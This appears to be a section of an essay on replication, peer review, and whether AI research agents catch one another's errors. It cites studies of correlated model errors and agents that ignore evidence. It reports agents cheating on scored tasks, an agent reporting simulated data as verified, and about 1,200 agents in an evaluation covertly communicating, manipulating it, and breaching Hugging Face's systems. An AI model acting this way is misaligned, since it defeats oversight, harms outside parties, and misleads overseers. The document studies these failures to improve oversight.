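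In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found a similar pattern among structural biologists. The Protein Data Bank records how well each protein structure fits the experimental data, which gave them an objective measure of quality. Scientists worked faster and less accurately on the most promising proteins, where competition was strongest. The pattern was weaker among structural genomics groups, which try to map as many proteins as possible and never publish papers about most of their structures. Since these groups care less about being first, the comparison suggests that racing accounts for at least part of the loss in quality, even if important proteins are also harder to study.

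### How many findings replicate

In 2015 a large group called the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. The replicators judged that 39 percent of the original findings had held up. By a stricter count, 36 percent of the replications gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

A much broader test followed in April 2026 as part of SCORE, a program funded by the US military research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan beforehand, and most replications had more than enough data to detect an effect as large as the original.

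By the most common definition, a replication succeeds if its result is statistically significant and shows the same pattern as the original. By that definition, 49.3 percent of papers and 55.1 percent of individual claims replicated. For about 40 percent of papers, the replication showed no clear effect, and for almost 10 percent it showed a significant effect with a different pattern. Success rates in the six disciplines ranged from 42.5 to 63.1 percent, though the highest figure is based on only 13 papers.

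Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other definitions, and the rates ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The highest rate came from pooling the data of the original study and the replication and testing whether the combined data show an effect. This test is generous because the pooled data include the original study, which Tyner and colleagues had selected for its positive result. Some of the lowest rates came from requiring the two effects to be about the same size, so a replication could count as a failure even if it found a larger effect than the original.

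The replications usually found much smaller effects. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, and a study is more likely to produce a positive result when chance inflates the effect it measures.

These figures do not mean that half of the claims are false. The replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect an effect of the original size, but much less power to detect one less than half as large. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalyzed the same data, correcting for the bias in the original studies and combining each one with its replication. It found an effect in 59.2 to 81.3 percent of the pairs, depending on the method. It also found that one original study and one replication, at the usual sample sizes, often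 contain too little information to decide whether the replication succeeded.

The calculation with 1,000 hypotheses is a simplification because it treats every hypothesis as either true or false and every result as either positive or negative. Many real claims seem to be partly right, with an effect that exists but is too small to matter as much as researchers thought. Repeated studies can correct such a claim by gradually revising the estimate of the effect's size.

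### What peer reviewers miss

Peer reviewers see far more papers than replicators do, so the quality of their judgments matters. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 26 percent of them. When the organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

These numbers are worse than they look, because NeurIPS rejects most submissions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree about a quarter, each rejects half of the papers the other accepts. Committees that chose a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about 37.5 percent. The reviewers did better than chance, but luck still played a large part in which papers got in.

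The experiments measured whether reviewers agreed, not whether they caught mistakes. Reviewers may disagree about whether a correct result is interesting, and they may all miss the same bug. Tiokhin describes the peer review of his priority-race model in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*. A reviewer at one journal found the model unsurprising, while a reviewer at the next called it a great contribution. None of the reviewers checked the code, and one apologized for not having had time. Tiokhin and his colleagues hired an outside party to check it.

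Reviewers might do better if editors asked them different questions, such as whether a finding would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), participants in SCORE were 76 to 78 percent accurate in predicting whether findings would replicate. Other researchers can therefore often tell which published findings are weak. None of the three automated methods that SCORE tested predicted replication consistently well.

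In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), Heesen and Bright proposed ending peer review before publication. Scientists would post their papers as soon as they thought them ready, and journals would review and select papers only afterwards. Other scientists would see results months sooner, and reviewers could spend less time on papers that few people will read. Heesen and Bright found no good evidence that review before publication improves science enough to justify the time and effort it takes.

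One reply is that people outside a field, such as doctors and journalists, need some sign that a specialist has examined a paper, and they might use the paper too early if that sign came only after publication. Review after publication would also depend on someone choosing to do it. Critics would probably choose famous papers first, so errors in obscure ones might go unnoticed. The proposal would not stop hasty work either. Heesen had already pointed out that scientists must decide quickly what to read and cite, with or without journals, so an erroneous paper can still earn credit before anyone refutes it.

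Evidence is lacking on both sides of the debate over whether peer review works. Results from NeurIPS show that review committees often disagree, but measuring what review contributes would require planting known errors in papers or comparing the reliability of reviewed and unreviewed work.

### What checkers need

To check a study, a researcher first has to know exactly how it was done. SCORE's researchers could get the data for only 24 percent of a sample of 600 papers. They then tested 143 papers for reproducibility, which in SCORE means running the same analysis on the same data.

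| Papers tested | Approximately the same result | Precisely the same result |
|---|---|---|
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |
| Authors shared data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Checkers had to rebuild the data from public sources | 38% | 11% |

Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. But checkers who cannot tell how a data set was put together may fail to reproduce even a correct result, and then they cannot say whether the authors made a mistake.

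Journals have since tightened their rules on sharing, but many articles are still hard to reproduce. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles that *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2 percent of them from the original authors' final data set, but only 28.4 percent from the raw data. The difficult part was working out how the original authors had cleaned the data, whom they had excluded and how they had built their variables.

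A checker who reruns a paper's original code will reproduce any bad choice in it, so access to the code does not make a check independent. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts per paper reanalyzed the data from 100 papers, each using their own approach. Only 34 percent of their analyses gave nearly the same effect as the original, although 74 percent led to the same conclusion. Separate analyses can therefore reveal how much a result depends on one team's decisions, but not whether the shared data are faulty. Finding such a fault requires new data, preferably collected with different instruments. Tyner and colleagues warn that even with new data, an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure and agree on a wrong interpretation.

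Finally, someone has to be willing to check other scientists' results. SCORE brought together 865 researchers, but only because a government agency paid for it. In *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022), Romero argues that in fields with low replication rates, nobody is responsible for confirming results. He proposes a separate reward system for researchers who specialize in replication, so that they would not have to compete for credit with those who make discoveries. Tiokhin helped found Red Team Market, a company through which scientists could pay for criticism of their work at any stage.

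Paid checkers would have their own incentives. Refuting a famous result attracts more attention than confirming it, and a checker paid by the authors may not want to disappoint them. A funder could reduce the bias toward refutation by paying the same for either outcome and, as SCORE did, having others review the plan before the replication starts.

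## Whether AI research agents catch each other's errors

SCORE needed 865 researchers and money from a government agency to check published findings. AI agents could make checking much cheaper, and an operator can order as many checks as it is willing to pay for. The value of those checks depends on whether the agents miss the same errors as the papers' authors, and on whether anyone corrects the errors they find.

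### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Suppose n reviewers are equally good, and let r be the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The equivalent number of independent reviewers is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey research. If each of n unrelated judgments has variance v, their average has variance v/n. A correlation of r between the judgments multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, which is equivalent to dividing n by the same amount. Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as 1.98. The effective number of reviewers can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

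Suppose, for example, that one error in nine is invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses a tenth of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20 percent of all errors, and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.5. Two reviewers together miss 12 percent, whereas two reviewers with uncorrelated misses would miss 4 percent. Nine reviewers still miss 11 percent, because adding reviewers doesn't help catch the invisible errors.

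Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the formula measures how much independent information a group has, but does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

Shared flaws weaken replication in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, scientists got 80 true and 45 false positive results, and a successful independent replication made a finding 97 percent likely to be true. If the replicator shares the original team's flaw, a false result that has passed once might pass again 60 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The replication would then confirm 64 true findings and 27 false ones, so only 70 percent of the findings that succeed twice would be true, up from 64 percent after a single study. The second success would multiply the odds that a finding is true by 1.33 (0.8/0.6) instead of 16 (0.8/0.05).

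Further repetition can even slightly reduce the share of successful findings that are true. Suppose the shared flaw gives the same wrong answer every time, while a study of a true effect still fails one time in five. Only 66 percent of the findings that all three studies support are then true, because the flawed results repeat more reliably than the true ones. If the third study instead came from a team without the flaw, the figure would be 97 percent.

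### How often models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies propose similar hypotheses, as the hivemind experiment showed, and also tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more often than chance too. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points.

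Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They then had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for each model's actual accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, gave a smaller Qwen model 71 percent and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate. A grader that would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading will mark that answer correct, which is a danger whenever research agents review one another.

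Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families (lines of related models, such as Claude or Llama). The models judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

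In Kohli's test, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models counted as fewer than three independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as four to six, but the comparison is rough because the right answers also came from people.

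Hossain and colleagues tested newer models by having them choose the better of two responses to a request. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar measurement for AI judges that checked product data for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Various models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
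| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six and five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models from different companies were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors overlapped heavily. Part of that overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, three accurate judges will all disagree with it and appear to err together. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key hardly changed the correlation among their small models, but such mistakes would matter more for judges that seldom err.

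Adding small models doubled the equivalent number of judges, because their errors had almost nothing in common with those of the leading models, but it did not reliably improve the verdicts. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best. Adding a less capable reviewer therefore helps an operator only if the benefit of its making different errors outweighs the harm of its making more of them.

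All of these tests use short questions with known answers, and judging research is a different task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, the criticisms made by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for two human reviewers. This shows that AI reviewers notice similar things, but not directly that they miss the same errors, because overlap in their criticisms reveals little about faults that none of them mentioned.

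### AI reviewers at conferences

The Agents4Science conference in October 2025 required an AI system to be the main author of every paper and also used AI reviewers. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three AI reviewers read each of the 253 complete submissions, and a human expert then assessed the 79 papers with the highest scores. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) lists the reviewers' models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which come from three different companies. This procedure lets a human catch a bad paper that the AI reviewers scored too high, but not a good paper that they scored too low.

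AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI review on a far larger scale for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system wrote a clearly labeled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. The survey is good evidence that people found the reviews useful, but weaker evidence that the reviews caught errors, because respondents could not report errors that both they and the AI missed.

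Scientists separately assessed each criticism in AI and human reviews of *Nature*-family papers. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

Researchers can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting known errors in papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the planted error among the paper's weaknesses 27 percent of the time. Sometimes it recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the review. These systems ran open-weight Qwen models, so the best current models may do better.

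For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) used language models to insert errors into papers, producing a test with 713 pairs of papers and errors. This method may miss the most worrying cases, because a model can hardly insert an error on purpose if it does not recognize it as one. The test will therefore tend to leave out errors that an AI author and an AI reviewer would both fail to recognize.

A reviewer can also use outside checks to rely less on its model's knowledge. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built a system that looks up cited papers, checks equations with computer algebra and runs code to check numbers. They compared it with eleven others on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers. It was better at catching wrong citations in astrophysics, but in machine learning the best single model caught about as many, apparently because the models' knowledge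 of that literature was better. Looking things up therefore seems to help most in fields where a model's knowledge is limited.

### Whether agents act on contrary evidence

Agents also need to revise their beliefs when evidence counts against them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs on tasks in eight areas, including simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. A language model labeled each step by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and the researchers looked for patterns in how the steps depended on one another.

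| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it | 53% |
| The agent changed a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68 percent is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. The figure was highest, at 82 percent, in tasks with a well-defined procedure, where an agent may have few beliefs to revise, but it was still 60 percent in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses. The three models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are no longer among the best, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labeling, including for its own runs. Human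 scientists ignore awkward results too, and only a comparison on the same tasks could show whether agents do it more often.

The problem persists in newer models. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), whose tests include Claude Opus 5.5, gave agents the same questions with the evidence intact, removed or reversed. When the evidence was reversed, only 61 percent of runs followed it. When the deciding evidence was removed, 35 percent of runs stated that the data could not settle the question, and 84 percent of those still gave the original answer. Agents may be recalling an answer from their training, or treating a plausible answer as safer than none.

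Agents working in a team can have evidence of an error and still not correct it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces how errors entered runs that failed. In 68 of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before its effects showed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the places as verified. The sample makes agents look worse than they are, since a run in which an agent corrected the error in time would probably not have failed.

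An operator could require agents to record what they believe and why. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tests a protocol that ties every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. Without the protocol, an agent that planned its own work spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. Agents using the protocol went through the whole cycle from hypothesis to revised belief. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that such measures can fix the problem. In their study, the software around a model accounted for 1.5 percent of the explained differences in success, compared with 41.4 percent for the model's reasoning ability. But neither of the two common setups they compared was designed to make agents revise their beliefs. Even under the protocol, an agent can record a change of belief neatly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

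### Two papers that failed review

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, observed how agents respond to criticism over several days. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

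They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments. But they had tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial data sets and dropped them within ten hours after negative results, much as Zollman's medical researchers drop a good treatment after an unlucky round. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no useful signal existed there.

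AI reviewers had pointed out many of these faults. The agents could consult a copy of themselves that saw only the finished paper, as well as three outside reviewing services. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the copy never recommended acceptance. It criticized the first paper for hand-picking personality traits, as did the human expert, who considered this one of the main problems. But it listed such serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't rethink their data or methods. Both agents also emphasized that an outside reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts.

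In these cases, the agents got useful criticism and failed to use it. The verdicts do not show that the AI reviewers were good judges, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same ones. The human experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw similar failures. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail in this way.

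### Replication by agents

Agents do much better at repeating a study than at designing one if they have the original code. In benchmarks such as CORE-Bench, they try to reproduce published results from a study's own code and data, and software can score the outcome automatically. To measure how much agents depend on the code, Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published estimates from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy.

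Claude Code and Codex both matched every estimate when they had the original code, but they exactly matched only about 1 percent or fewer when they had just a description of the methods. When they also had the statistical model and the published results, Codex matched 39 percent, while Claude Code stayed below 1 percent. The agents got the direction and significance of the estimates right much more often. From the methods description alone, Claude Code did so for 69 percent of the estimates and Codex for 78 percent, and both exceeded 91 percent when they also had the statistical model.

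Alizadeh and colleagues blame most of the remaining mismatches on the original paper. It did not explain, for example, how its authors had treated a code for missing incomes in a 1996 survey, and different runs handled the code in different reasonable ways. The comparison also exposed a misprint in a published table, where an estimate had two stars for significance although its test statistic justified only one. Human checkers face the same gaps in documentation, as the attempts to reproduce articles from *Psychological Science* showed.

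An agent that redoes a study from its written description checks it more independently than one that reruns the original code, but it often gets different numbers for reasons unrelated to whether the finding is true. Like human checkers, agents need new data to find faults in the original data, and they can collect it easily in a computer simulation but not in a laboratory or a survey.

### Cheap checks and proof checkers

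Even so, agents could remove several of the obstacles that keep human scientists from checking one another. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that AI could make science cheaper and more reproducible, but warns that it could also automate error. One of his examples is Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. It stored rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them and revised the probability of each based on the results. Adam shows that designers can build a machine to update systematically on evidence, though it worked on a much narrower range of problems than language models do.

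When a replication takes only computing time, an operator can require one before any agent builds on a new result. The operator can also log everything that failed. Suppose an agent tests 20 false ideas, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. It has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one positive result. That result will mislead readers who see it alone, but if they can also see the other attempts, they will know to ask for another test. Journals seldom publish such failures, but software can record them automatically.

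Agents also have no career that depends on a striking result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented data. The agents dropped their more marketable claims in favor of negative results, and they supplied a script for reproducing every result. Their operators may still have an interest in striking results, since a company can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the ones that get in. Agents that work toward a score can also gain from cheating, and Anthropic caught and disqualified some that did.

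The best case for automated checking comes from mathematics. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Those rules don't come from the text used to train the agents' models, so the checker doesn't share the models' blind spots. Bisht and colleagues note that it either confirms a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. If an agent's proof passes, more reviewers add almost no further assurance that its steps are valid.

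A program can check a proof only if it is written in a formal language the program can read. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 include both formalized and unformalized results. For a formalized result, a mathematician mainly has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass. For an unformalized result, somebody still has to follow the whole argument, and an AI reviewer might miss the same faulty step that the AI author missed.

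Few other fields have a checker this good. Bisht and colleagues give the example of new battery materials, where a quantum-mechanical calculation of a material's stability takes hours and is only approximate. Making the material can take months, and chemists must then interpret what they have made. In machine learning, a test on hidden data comes closer to a proof checker, but agents may learn to raise the score without improving the research.

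Agents may even attack the verifier. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated. The agents found an unauthorized way to communicate and organized efforts to manipulate the evaluation. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to learn how the evaluation worked. An operator therefore has to keep the verifier out of the agents' reach.

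### Outside reviewers, sealed judgments and registered plans

One of Törnberg's proposed rules for research communities of AI agents is that reviewers should come from other operators and, where possible, other model families. The measurements suggest that changing the family helps only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. At those correlations, two reviewers who each missed 20 percent of the errors would both miss 12.5 percent if they came from the same family and 9.4 percent if they came from different families, compared with 4 percent if their misses were independent. Kohli found a smaller difference, and Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

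Having a different operator check the work could help in ways that these studies did not measure, because they gave every model the same kind of question. Another operator writes its own instructions and may use its own code and data, so it would not repeat a mistake in the first operator's setup. A competitor also has a motive to look for faults, though it may exaggerate them, and companies that keep their research secret will not submit it to a rival. An operator that works alone can partly imitate an outside check by giving its checking agents new instructions and making them write new code. Research City partly does this by giving some investigators the role of skeptic.

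Törnberg also suggests that reviewers record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. This would stop one confident reviewer from swaying the others, and the record would show how much they agreed beforehand. It cannot remove errors that reviewers already have. Kohli's nine models answered separately and still made the same mistakes. The method also fails if agents find another way to communicate, as the OpenAI agents did.

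When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to favor results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but its conclusions did. Preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they see the results, makes such a change easy to see if the plan states what result would count as support. Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry for all hypotheses that AI systems generate, which would also show how many attempts each reported success took.

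A plan does little good if nobody compares it with the finished study. Even under neutral instructions, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many analyses as its plans implied, and the human teams ran 1.8 times as many as theirs implied. Registration also would not slow agents down the way it slows human scientists, because agents can write a plan almost instantly. They could fill a registry with plans they never carry out.

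To make sure enough checking gets done, Törnberg suggests that operators should earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. Operators might respond with superficial reviews or agree to approve each other's work, so the reviews would need reviewing too. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that follows several of these rules, but he presents the rules as hypotheses to test.

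He proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, and using manuscripts with known errors to see which rules work. The trial could compare reviewers from one model family with reviewers from several, and reviewers who submit their judgments privately with reviewers who discuss them openly. People or a proof checker should supply some of the errors, so the test includes mistakes the models do not recognize. The trial should also count how many errors the authors then correct, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study received much of the right criticism and still submitted papers that failed.
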